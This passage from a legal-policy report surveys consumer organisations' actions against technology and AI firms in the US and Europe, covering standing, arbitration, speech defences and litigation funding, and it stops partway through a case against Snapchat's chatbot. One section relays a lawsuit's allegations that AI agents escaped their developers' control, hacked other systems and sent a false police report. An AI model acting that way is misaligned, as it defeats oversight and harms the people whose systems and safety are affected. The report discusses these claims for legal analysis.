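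RentGrow asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Leslie Meek refused on 21 November 2025 in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant RentGrow, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss*. RentGrow had made four main arguments:

- *NACA had not identified the consumers it represented.* The judge held that the District's consumers, including those whom RentGrow screened, were a sufficiently clear group. NACA's long record of work on inaccurate consumer reports connected it to their interests.
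- *The CPPA did not apply, because RentGrow sold its reports to landlords and not to consumers.* The judge replied that the Act covers businesses that supply services "either directly or indirectly".
- *NACA's allegations were too general.* The judge found it plausible that RentGrow had misrepresented the accuracy and quality of its service. Whether its statements were misleading was a question for a jury.
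- *Federal credit reporting law overrode the claim.* The federal provisions that RentGrow cited cover negligence claims and the time limits for handling disputes. NACA's claim involved neither.

The second answer is the most useful for AI cases. A developer that sells access to its model may never deal with the people its customers use it on, such as job applicants or tenants. By Judge Meek's reasoning, the developer could still be a "merchant" under the CPPA, which would let an organisation sue the developer as well as the deployer. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the Court of Appeals may take a narrower view.

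Companies in this industry automate much of their screening, but the order does not describe how RentGrow produces its reports or mention AI. The judge had to assume that NACA's factual allegations were true, so NACA still has to prove that the reports were inaccurate.

The judge examined most closely the allegation that RentGrow misled landlords through public and contractual statements about its accuracy. The tenants, who suffered the harm, may never have read those statements. The case is therefore partly about outputs and partly about advertising. The errors in the reports matter because they would make RentGrow's promises false.

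### Does a user's arbitration agreement bind the organisation?

Many American companies require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI's terms for US consumers have included such a clause. If such clauses also bound organisations that sue on consumers' behalf, a company could block most CPPA cases by including one in its terms.

The Court of Appeals has a case on this question, which NACA brought against Gemini Trust Company, a cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Google's Gemini model. NACA alleges that Gemini's user agreement falsely tells customers that they have given up their federal rights against fraudulent transfers. Gemini argues that NACA merely stands in for Gemini's users, and that NACA cannot sue in court because those users agreed to arbitrate and cannot sue there themselves.

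In March 2026 the District's attorney general supported NACA in the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *The District of Columbia's Brief as Amicus Curiae in Support of Appellee* (2026). The brief makes three main points:

1. The CPPA requires that consumers could "bring an action", but does not say where. Starting an arbitration is one way to bring an action. Other District laws specify "in court" when lawmakers mean a court.
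2. A contract does not bind someone who never agreed to it. Gemini's users did not transfer their claims to NACA, which is enforcing the public's right to truthful information.
3. The Federal Arbitration Act makes people keep their own agreements to arbitrate. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's agreement did not bind a federal agency that sued the employer.

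The second point is more persuasive than the first. Most people would take "bring an action" to mean going to court, and the *ClientEarth* ruling ties an organisation's right to sue closely to the consumer's. The comparison with *Waffle House* is also imperfect, because NACA is not a public authority. But Gemini's reading would produce a strange result, since lawmakers widened standing in 2013 partly to help consumers who had no realistic way to sue. The Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia cites research showing that almost nobody pursues individual arbitration and that the filing fee alone can exceed the value of a claim.

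Even if NACA wins, a company could argue that an organisation that ran its own tests on a chatbot agreed to arbitrate, because opening an account normally means accepting the company's terms. Organisations should read the terms before testing and opt out of arbitration if the terms allow it.

### California's unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, so a claimant can use the statute to enforce rules that don't allow private lawsuits. A practice can also be unfair without breaking another law. Courts can order a company to stop the practice and return money it took from people, but they cannot award damages.

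Anyone could once sue under this law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused it by threatening small businesses with lawsuits over trivial breaches and demanding settlements. In 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have "lost money or property" as a result of the practice.

The California Supreme Court decided in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation's own spending can meet this test. The health insurer Aetna had threatened to drop doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members how to respond. The court held that this paid time was a loss of money or property.

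Under the ruling, the organisation must have spent the resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission, and work on the lawsuit itself does not count. A children's charity that cancelled a reading programme to write warnings for parents about a particular companion app would have a good argument, but a group that paid for tests only to prepare a case against the app would not.

| Court | What a non-profit must show | Does its own spending give it standing? | Must someone have been deceived? |
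|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court | A concrete injury to itself or a member | Not by itself | Depends on the law it relies on |
| District of Columbia, under the CPPA | A purpose that includes consumer protection, and a sufficient connection to consumers who could bring an action | It doesn't need to spend anything | No |
| California, under the Unfair Competition Law | A loss of money or property caused by the practice | Yes, if it was countering the practice and not preparing the lawsuit | No, although a claim of fraud requires that the public is likely to be deceived |

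### The November 2026 lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits used the California law to bring a much more ambitious case, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXSI, in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's online safety; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

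The case is about how AI models behave, but most of the alleged victims were not using them. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. The plaintiffs also cite unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, an attempt to hack a university's digital library, and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

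They also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

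- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in most intellectual tasks
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that these practices create a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people.

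The claim about hacking has the firmest legal basis because computer crime laws already forbid unauthorised access. California's main computer crime offence requires a person to act "knowingly", and the companies may argue that no employee knew what the agents were doing. But a state law in force since January 2026 prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiffs could also argue that a company that keeps deploying an agent after several such incidents knows what the agent is likely to do.

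No law clearly forbids a company from developing superintelligence, so for that part of the case the plaintiffs must rely on nuisance law or the broad concept of unfairness. Private parties can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them differently from the general public, and the companies will probably argue that the Unfair Competition Law does not remove this condition.

To establish standing, the plaintiffs cite their own spending. They allege that advances in AI forced them to redirect resources from planned activities, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) mentions that the Irreplaceable Education Fund moved resources from other work to AI risks.

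This follows the *Aetna* ruling closely but may be harder to prove. Aetna's policy affected the association's own members, and the association's staff spent the time responding to that one policy. The four groups have to connect their spending to each defendant's practices, and the companies may say that the groups were worried about AI in general. The Alliance for Secure AI faces a further difficulty because it usually works on AI, so it may have diverted little from other work. The case can continue if any one of the four has standing.

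The plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than the best ones they had when the case began. They also want it to stop the companies from using AI, without human control, to conduct or direct research into more capable systems. The first order would be far broader than a typical consumer injunction, since it would apply even to a new model that was safer than the old one. California judges can decline to act under the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to decide complex economic policy, and the companies are likely to ask the court to decline on that ground.

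They may also point to existing safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September that asks companies to commission outside safety checks. As EconoTimes notes, the accord has no mandatory timetable or penalties, so it gives the judge little reason to think the danger has been dealt with.

Meta declined to comment on the case, and the other companies did not immediately respond, Claims Journal reported. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that some AI executives have themselves supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. But agreeing with competitors to slow down has legal risks. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally doing so, Bot Mutiny reports. A court order would not carry the same risk, because the companies would be obeying a judge.

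No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no court appears to have ruled on the case since. Florida and a group of eight other states have brought their own cases against OpenAI, and they do not have to show that they diverted resources.

### Complaints about chatbot therapists

A group that cannot or does not want to sue can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices under a law that private groups cannot enforce in court. Anyone may complain, but the agency has no duty to investigate or reply.

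In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and about 20 other groups asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Users create many of the characters on these services. The groups reported that some characters claimed to be licensed therapists and gave licence numbers. Some also promised confidentiality, although the terms of service let the companies use what people typed.

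This complaint was about outputs that described the service itself. The groups could also check the promise of confidentiality against the companies' written terms.

Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into both companies in August 2025. In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and how they make money from users' attention. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Its questions focused on children and teenagers. It did not present the study as a reply to the complaint.

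The FTC went further in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, and on 14 October demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These demands are more serious than an industry study because they can lead to enforcement. But they came 16 months after the complaint and followed a series of hacking incidents, so it would be wrong to credit the groups with them. The FTC does not appear to have penalised any company over the therapist characters.

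The FTC has acted more decisively over advertising. DoNotPay promoted its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, under an order finalised in 2025. Because DoNotPay wrote the slogan itself, the FTC did not have to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's words.

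### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

An organisation that gets past standing and arbitration still has to deal with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to punish or prevent speech. Courts apply it to private lawsuits too, because a judge's order is an act of government. AI companies argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, or at least that users have a right to receive them.

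In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the case over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway found that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. However, she accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision. Other courts are free to disagree with it.

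Even if AI output counts as speech, the First Amendment does not block every lawsuit over it. The amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so a company is unlikely to succeed in using it to defend a false safety claim. A companion app's false claim to be a licensed therapist resembles advertising because it also helps sell the service.

Bad advice is better protected from liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia when picking mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability law did not apply to the ideas and information in the book, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. As with the newspaper in *Krone*, the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot developer builds the system that produces the advice. But a judge who worries about discouraging useful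 information may still find the comparison attractive.

Warnings can also help a company. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the claim, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. The journalist's disbelief would matter much less under the CPPA, where the test is whether a practice tends to mislead reasonable consumers.

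In the San Francisco case, the companies could argue that the proposed freeze violates the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code can be protected speech, so a ban on developing models might restrict what researchers can write. This defence is much weaker against the hacking claims, because breaking into a computer is conduct even when an agent does it by writing code.

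Speech defences can also be expensive for the organisation that sues. California and the District of Columbia let a defendant ask for early dismissal of a lawsuit that targets its speech on a public issue. Washington Gas filed such a request when ClientEarth sued it, although the court dismissed the case on other grounds. In California, a defendant that wins this way can usually recover its legal fees, but the state exempts some lawsuits brought purely in the public interest.

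### Does platform immunity cover chatbots?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually cannot sue a social network over a user's false post. The protection does not apply to content that the service helped create or develop.

A chatbot's answer fits this immunity poorly because the company's own model composes it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-generated content might fall outside the law for this reason, though his remark was not a ruling. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI.

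A company has a better argument when the chatbot closely repeats someone else's words, for example by quoting a website. It could make the same argument when the user who created a character supplied its false qualifications. An organisation could answer that the user wrote only a short description, while the model produced the licence number and the reassuring replies.

Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss the *Garcia* case, and no federal appeals court appears to have decided whether the law protects a chatbot's original answers. Section 230 immunity also conflicts with a free speech defence, because a company claiming immunity has to show that the answers came from somebody else, while a company claiming free speech has to present them as its own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court used similar reasoning when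 it held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a choking challenge to a 10-year-old girl, who died attempting it.

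## What did earlier actions against technology companies achieve, and what did they cost?

Consumer organisations were bringing actions against technology companies long before chatbots became popular. Six of their cases, none about AI, suggest how long an action against an AI developer might take and what it might change.

### Cases to stop a practice

When users of Facebook's App Center clicked "Play now" on a free game, they shared personal data with the game's maker and let it post messages in their name. In 2012 vzbv warned Facebook that this broke German law and gave it until 4 September to stop, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *German consumer group warns Facebook over users' privacy*. vzbv had announced a lawsuit by early December, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Sued Over App Center Data Sharing In Germany* (2012).

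The final judgment of Germany's highest civil court, Bundesgerichtshof's *App-Zentrum III* (2025), records what happened next:

- **October 2014:** A Berlin court rules for vzbv.
- **September 2017:** An appeal court confirms the ruling.
- **May 2020:** The Bundesgerichtshof pauses the case to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether associations may sue over breaches of the GDPR.
- **April 2022:** The Court of Justice allows such actions.
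- **July 2022:** Meta promises to stop the practice, to pay a penalty if it breaks the promise, and to cover the legal costs.
- **November 2022:** The Bundesgerichtshof asks the Court of Justice a second question.
- **July 2024:** The Court of Justice again answers in vzbv's favour.
- **March 2025:** The Bundesgerichtshof rejects Meta's appeal.

vzbv won its first judgment within two years but waited another ten for a final one. Part of the delay came from two questions of EU law that the Court of Justice has now answered, so a similar case should be faster today. The only money vzbv won, apart from interest and legal costs, was 200 euros for the warning letter.

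Meta made its promise three months after the first EU ruling, which suggests that the lawsuit influenced it. vzbv neither accepted nor rejected the promise, and the Bundesgerichtshof held that vzbv had a legitimate interest in having the open legal questions answered. The last 32 months of the case therefore set a precedent but probably changed little on Facebook.

Consumer organisations could still rely on this precedent in claims about free chatbots. The court held that a consumer who clicks "Play now" on a free game takes a transactional decision, because people often give their data in exchange for online services.

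vzbv's case against WhatsApp has also been slow. In 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share user data with Facebook, its owner, and vzbv sued in January 2017. heise online's *Setback for WhatsApp* reports that a Berlin court prohibited the data transfer almost a decade after the change. Data protection authorities had got a partial result much sooner, when Facebook paused its use of European WhatsApp data for advertising in November 2016.

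The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, sued Microsoft in 2025 over real-time bidding. In this system, companies bid for advertising space on a web page while it loads, and receive information about the person viewing it. According to The Global Legal Post, the council wants the court to declare the practice unlawful and forbid it, but is not asking for compensation. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it would close its tool for buying this advertising space, but kept the service that helps websites sell it.

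### The complaint about TikTok

In February 2021 BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, complained about TikTok to the European Commission and national authorities. Its members in 15 countries supported the complaint. They objected to unfair contract terms, hidden advertising aimed at children, unclear information about data use, and the rules for the virtual coins that users buy to reward performers.

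The authorities negotiated with TikTok instead of taking it to court. In June 2022, 16 months after the complaint, TikTok agreed to label paid advertisements more clearly and to let users report undisclosed ones. It also promised to ban advertisements for alcohol and "get rich quick" schemes, show the price of coins in local currency, and explain that users can cancel a purchase within 14 days.

TikTok paid no fine and its users received no compensation. BEUC was disappointed that the authorities closed the case without stopping personalised advertising to children. TikTok's commitments mostly dealt with labels, prices and advertising rules, which outsiders can check, and did not require it to change how its algorithm chooses videos. A similar negotiation with an AI company might improve its labels and warnings without changing the model's answers.

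A separate claim for damages has taken far longer. The Dutch foundation Take Back Your Privacy sued TikTok in June 2021, partly over its use of children's data. According to BEUC's *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2025), an appeal court decided only in October 2025 that the foundation could use a collective claim to seek compensation for non-material harm, such as distress or loss of control over personal data.

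### Claims for compensation

The Privacy Collective, another Dutch foundation, brought one of Europe's largest privacy claims in August 2020, against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce. The foundation objected to cookies that the companies used to track people and target advertisements, according to DutchNews.nl's *Consumer privacy group files privacy breach court case against Oracle and Salesforce* (2020). Houthoff's *Damages class action against Oracle and Salesforce admissible* (2024) reports that it claimed 5 billion euros from each company on behalf of ten million Dutch internet users, or at least 500 euros per user.

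The courts have spent six years deciding whether the foundation may bring the claim. In December 2021, a court in Amsterdam ruled that it could not, because it did not represent enough of the people concerned. The appeal court disagreed in June 2024, accepting online "likes" as support. On 17 July 2026, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeal court had set the threshold too low, as Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) explains.

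An organisation now needs genuine support among the people it represents (Lagro, *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). The judgment leaves open how many supporters are enough (Wijn & Stael, *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA*). The Privacy Collective was still inviting people to join in November 2026 on its sign-up page, *Steun onze zaak tegen Oracle & Salesforce*. The ruling makes the Dutch opt-out system less attractive for a new AI safety charity, which may have expertise but few supporters.

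Oracle has left the advertising technology business. A lawyer for the foundation told the Dutch technology magazine Computable that the case may have contributed. But Oracle's revenue from that business had fallen from $2 billion to $300 million in two years, which was reason enough to close it.

In 2022, vzbv sued the ticket seller Eventim for not refunding customers for events cancelled during the pandemic, and more than 5,000 people joined the claim. Under a settlement reached in January 2026, they can each request a 20-euro voucher, according to the March issue of BEUC's *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026). If 5,000 people do so, the vouchers will be worth 100,000 euros in total.

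Overcharging cases can bring in much more money. The Portuguese consumer organisation DECO sued three telephone and internet companies over a 2016 price increase, and in September 2025 a Lisbon court ordered them to repay nearly 40 million euros to over 1.6 million customers, about 25 euros each.

Organisations can also ask for an injunction first and money later. In 2022, Amazon raised the price of its Prime subscription from 69 to 89.90 euros a year. German courts ruled that the contract term it had used to do this was invalid, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW relied on those rulings when it sued for refunds in December 2025.

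Compensation for non-financial harm is developing slowly. In December 2024, vzbv filed a collective action against Meta over a leak of Facebook users' data. Shortly before, according to vzbv, the Bundesgerichtshof had ruled that 100 euros could be suitable compensation for losing control of one's data. At that amount, a claim for a million people would be worth 100 million euros, but each person would have to be entitled to compensation and sign up.

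### How long the cases took and what changed

| Case | Start and end | Result | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| vzbv v. Facebook (App Center) | December 2012 to March 2025 | Injunction and 200 euros in warning costs | Promised to stop in July 2022, before the final judgment |
| vzbv v. WhatsApp | January 2017; first ruling nearly ten years after the 2016 change | Injunction | Paused advertising use of the data in November 2016, before the lawsuit |
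| The Privacy Collective v. Oracle and Salesforce | August 2020; unfinished | None yet | Oracle left the business, mainly for commercial reasons |
| BEUC's complaint about TikTok | February 2021 to June 2022 | Commitments to the authorities | Labels, advertising rules and information about coins |
| vzbv v. Eventim | 2022 to January 2026 | Settlement with 20-euro vouchers | No change to its practices reported |
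| Irish Council for Civil Liberties v. Microsoft | 2025; apparently unfinished | None yet | Announced the closure of its ad-buying tool around the time of the lawsuit |

Two of the six cases led to an injunction, and one produced something of financial value for consumers. No court has awarded compensation in any of them. The complaint about TikTok, which no court handled, led to the most change in the shortest time.

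None of the companies changed its practice because of a final judgment. Facebook changed its practice before then, and the Eventim dispute concerned cancellations that had already happened. A company that expects to lose may change before a court orders it to, so a pending case can be useful even if the judgment comes too late. But the organisation cannot count on this, and a company that stops voluntarily may resume the practice.

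Six cases are too few for a reliable average, but the Dutch experience is similar. Xandra Kramer, a law professor who helped evaluate the country's collective action law after its first five years, told BEUC that only one compensation claim had reached a final judgment on its merits, and the claimant lost. About a quarter of all cases sought compensation. Kramer blames much of the delay on the preliminary stage, when courts check the organisation's governance, finances and support, and the parties can appeal before the court considers what the company did.

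### Volkswagen as a benchmark

Volkswagen sold cars with illegal emissions software in both the United States and Europe, which allows a comparison of payouts. It settled with US consumers for more than 9.5 billion dollars, according to *A law from 1634 is why Europeans cannot sue Big Tech together* (Stanciuc, 2026). That sum includes the price of cars it bought back.

In Germany, vzbv negotiated a settlement with Volkswagen in 2020 worth up to 830 million euros for about 260,000 customers, or roughly 3,200 euros each. Dutch owners waited until September 2025, ten years after the scandal broke, for an agreement that covers more than 100,000 vehicles and pays between 300 and 2,500 euros. In France, where Volkswagen had sold nearly 950,000 of the cars, a group action by the consumer organisation CLCV was still pending in June 2026, according to that month's issue of BEUC's *From Collective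 Harm to Redress*.

American class actions explain only part of the difference. Volkswagen also faced stricter emissions rules in the US, and authorities there pursued the company at the same time. Still, the case shows what European consumers can expect even when a company has admitted cheating and the victims own an identifiable product with a market price. Most people harmed by a chatbot would have a weaker claim than a Volkswagen owner.

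### Who pays for the cases

An organisation that sues usually has to pay its lawyers and experts for years before it can recover anything. If it loses, most European courts also make it pay at least some of the other side's costs.

The cost depends mainly on the type of case. Germany bases court and lawyers' fees on the value in dispute, which it caps at 250,000 euros for cases under its Injunctions Act, so an association can estimate its losses in advance. In the United Kingdom, the funder of a compensation claim against the payment company Mastercard asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal for 40 million pounds just to recover its investment.

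Consumer organisations pay for cases in several ways:

- *Their own income.* vzbv receives most of its money from the German government, while Which? earns much of its income from subscriptions to its product reviews. A lawsuit competes with the rest of the organisation's work.
- *Public grants.* In February 2026 the EU invited qualified entities to apply for grants to improve their ability to protect consumers.
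- *Costs from the losing company.* These arrive after the case has ended and may not cover everything.
- *Commercial litigation funding.* An investor pays the costs in return for a share of any money won, and loses the investment if the claim fails.

The European Commission estimated the European market for third-party litigation funding at about 1 billion euros in 2019, according to Mayer Brown's *The State of Third-Party Litigation Funding in the US, UK and EU* (2026), which adds that reliable data are scarce. It also cites a forecast that the UK market will reach 3.7 billion pounds by 2028.

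EU law already bars funders from steering the organisation's decisions, including those about settlements, in a way that harms consumers, and from paying for a claim against their own competitor (Article 10 of the RAD). Courts can make the organisation refuse or change the funding. Germany also rejects a redress action if the funder would receive more than 10% of what the company pays, which makes most claims unattractive to investors.

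Even a large organisation may depend on funders. In April 2026 the UK tribunal allowed Which? to pursue a claim against Apple for up to £2 billion on behalf of about 40 million iPhone and iPad users. Which? alleges that Apple unlawfully favoured its own cloud storage. Law360's *Consumer Group Drops Part Of $3B Apple Claim Over Funding* reports that in October the tribunal ordered a consumer group to withdraw part of a cloud storage claim against Apple because of funding difficulties. Law360's description matches Which?'s case.

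### Ireland's ban on outside funding

Ireland forbids most commercial litigation funding under two doctrines. *Maintenance* means supporting someone else's lawsuit without a legitimate interest in it, and *champerty* means doing so for a share of the winnings. As Stanciuc recounts, Ireland put both into a statute in 1634 and kept them after England abolished the offences in 1967.

The Irish Supreme Court confirmed the ban on third-party litigation funding in a case brought by the telephone company Persona, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *EU Hits Pause on Third‑Party Litigation Funding*. A March 2025 European Commission study found Ireland to be a clear outlier in the EU, according to the firm's *Third Party Litigation Funding in Ireland*.

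The action against Microsoft is the only one anyone has filed in Ireland. Stanciuc, citing Politico, blames the ban. The ban is a likely cause, since a non-profit can rarely afford a long case against a company like Google. But Ireland's procedure has existed only since April 2024, and requiring every consumer to sign up also discourages claims for money.

Europeans can often sue outside Ireland, so the article's title is an overstatement. vzbv, for example, sued Facebook's Irish company in Berlin. In December 2025 the Court of Justice let Dutch courts hear a claim against Apple over its App Store, because Apple designed the store for the Dutch market. The funding ban mainly affects organisations that want compensation for consumers from many countries in a single case, which they would naturally bring in the company's home court. The Global Legal Post expects Irish cases to seek mainly injunctions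 until lawmakers change the funding rules.

Ireland's ban on third-party litigation funding may be weakening. In two 2025 judgments, the High Court hinted at more flexibility, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *Representative actions and litigation funding in 2025* (2025). Lonergan's *Is it time for a new dawn for third-party litigation funding in Ireland?* (2026) describes growing debate about reform among Irish lawyers and politicians. The main argument for keeping the ban is that Ireland's economy depends on the companies that funded cases would target.

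### The obstacles BEUC found

In November 2025 BEUC published a checklist of what collective redress still needs. It lists five obstacles, and BEUC's newsletters from 2025 and 2026 give examples of most of them.

Bulgaria has had collective actions since 2006, but organisations rarely used them, partly because the loser pays the winner's legal costs and claimants had no workable way to recover their expenses. A law of February 2026 removed court fees but did not solve this funding problem, and lawmakers rejected a fund for representative actions. A claim for compensation now fails unless at least ten consumers join in time; the previous minimum was two.

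Organisations still have to argue about which country's courts may hear a case. In April 2026 Italy's highest court referred such a dispute, involving a cruise company, to its joint chambers. The company is established outside the EU and operates in Italy through related local companies, an arrangement many AI developers could also have.

BEUC wants courts to shift the burden of proof and make it easier to obtain documents. In January 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that, in competition cases, an organisation can request evidence before suing if it is reasonably credible that the breach caused harm. That ruling interprets competition law, so it does not automatically help in a case about a chatbot.

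Many courts hesitate to award money for non-material harm, such as distress or loss of control over data, especially to a large group whose members suffered differently. In the TikTok case, the Amsterdam appeal court said that judges can divide the group into categories later.

*Links with public enforcement.* A regulator's finding can save an organisation years of work. In the UK, car buyers obtained a £92.75 million settlement from five shipping companies in January 2026, after the European Commission found in 2018 that the companies had fixed prices. Most AI cases do not yet have such a finding to build on.

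Some governments have also been slow to let organisations sue. Spain should have implemented the RAD by December 2022 but still had not done so by June 2026, and its parliament had by then extended the deadline for amendments to the bill 49 times. Luxembourg adopted its law in October 2025 but set no time limit for deciding whether a claim is admissible. Belgium had introduced a six-month limit after frustrating delays.

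There appears to be no public count of the qualified entities that have sued for compensation. BEUC's three newsletters from November 2025 to June 2026 mention roughly a dozen European organisations with such claims, a few of them repeatedly, including vzbv, CLCV and the Dutch Consumentenbond. The newsletters cover only a selection of cases, so the true number is higher. But an organisation that has never brought a redress action is unlikely to bring its first against an AI developer, since the law is uncertain and the defendant can afford a long case.

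### Do funders encourage abusive lawsuits?

Businesses object that the investors who fund lawsuits, not consumers, increasingly decide which companies are sued. Funders want a return, so they prefer claims on behalf of millions of people against a company rich enough to settle. In an opt-out system, most of those people never asked anyone to sue. Even a company that has done nothing wrong may pay to avoid years of legal fees and bad publicity, and it may pass the cost on to its customers or stop offering a useful product.

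In a British case about train fares, the operator agreed to pay up to 25 million pounds, but passengers claimed only about 216,000 pounds. The British claim against Mastercard began with a demand for 14 billion pounds and settled for 200 million, which the funder opposed as too low. In November 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal called one consumer organisation a "gratuitous busybody" after it tried to intervene in 14 cases, according to Law360's *'Busybody' Charity Blocked From Intervening In Google Case*.

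Several publications argue that the problem is growing. CMS's *European Class Action Report 2025* describes class actions as a significant strategic risk for companies in Europe, driven partly by litigation funders and aggressive law firms. It considers the UK, the Netherlands and Portugal the riskiest countries. *Litigation Nation*, from the think tank Civitas, calls for more transparency about litigation funding in the UK. Mary Harney, a former Irish deputy prime minister, warns in a foreword to a 2025 publication by the think tank ECIPE against Ireland becoming a "playground for speculative litigation".

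Supporters of litigation funding reply that without it many companies could keep what they gained by breaking the law. The legal scholars Alexander Morell and Daniel Schellenberg, whose work BEUC summarises, argue that scattered victims cannot organise a case themselves and that funders solve this. In October 2025 the UK tribunal found that Apple had overcharged for apps and in-app purchases, in a claim that a commercial funder had financed. About 36 million users lost an estimated 1.5 billion pounds, about 42 pounds each, which is too little for most people to sue over.

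Courts also control funders more closely than critics sometimes suggest. The UK tribunal refused the 40 million pounds requested by the funder of the case against Mastercard. In the Netherlands, the foundation SOMI sued the social network X in August 2024 over data leaks, targeted advertising and hate speech. According to SOMI (2026), the court let the case proceed only in October 2026, after SOMI had proved that it had enough money and that its own board controlled the claim. Portuguese judges have asked the Court of Justice whether an organisation is still independent if its funder pays its board members.

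The Netherlands has not seen a flood of lawsuits since 2020, when organisations gained the right to sue for damages there. They brought about 25 collective actions a year before the change and have brought 18 to 20 a year since. An expert forum that the European Commission set up concluded in November 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a need for EU legislation on funding. Business groups could answer that the size of cases matters more than their number, and that a company may settle a threatened claim before it appears in any statistics.

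The criticism is more convincing when it is about where the money goes. The consumer group Which? brings such claims itself, yet it told the UK government that consumers' direct benefit from the opt-out system had so far been disappointing. Banning funders would make that benefit even smaller. It would be more useful to require organisations to disclose funding agreements, limit the funder's share and pay consumers automatically where companies know whom they overcharged. A bill in New Jersey would require disclosure to the court and cap the funder's share at 25%. But a cap as low as Germany's 10% may leave few investors willing to take the risk.

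A case that only seeks an injunction produces no money for a funder to share, so consumer organisations are unlikely to find investors for a lawsuit to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. They would have to pay for it from their own budgets or from grants, and an organisation with a small legal department may be able to afford only one such case at a time.

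## What have consumer organisations brought over AI products so far?

Consumer organisations have mostly challenged the contract terms, data use and user interfaces around AI models. Of the eight actions outside the United States described below, two concern what a model said or produced, and one of those led to a court order. Other claimants have gone further. In March 2026, for example, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse won an order that bars the developer of the chatbot Grok from letting it undress people in pictures.

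### vzbv's case against Snapchat

Snapchat accepts users from the age of 13. Its chatbot, My AI, is based on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Before people first used the chatbot, Snap told them in a pop-up that My AI could use what they typed to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including advertisements.

vzbv sent Snap a warning letter on 24 October 2023 and filed its lawsuit on 22 March 2024, according to Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*. The judges ruled on 17 September 2026 and accepted every claim. The order of the Landgericht Köln forbids the Snap Group to do three things in its dealings with consumers, each as shown in one of vzbv's screenshots:

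1. process personal data collected through My AI for advertising without a legal basis, in the way the pop-up described
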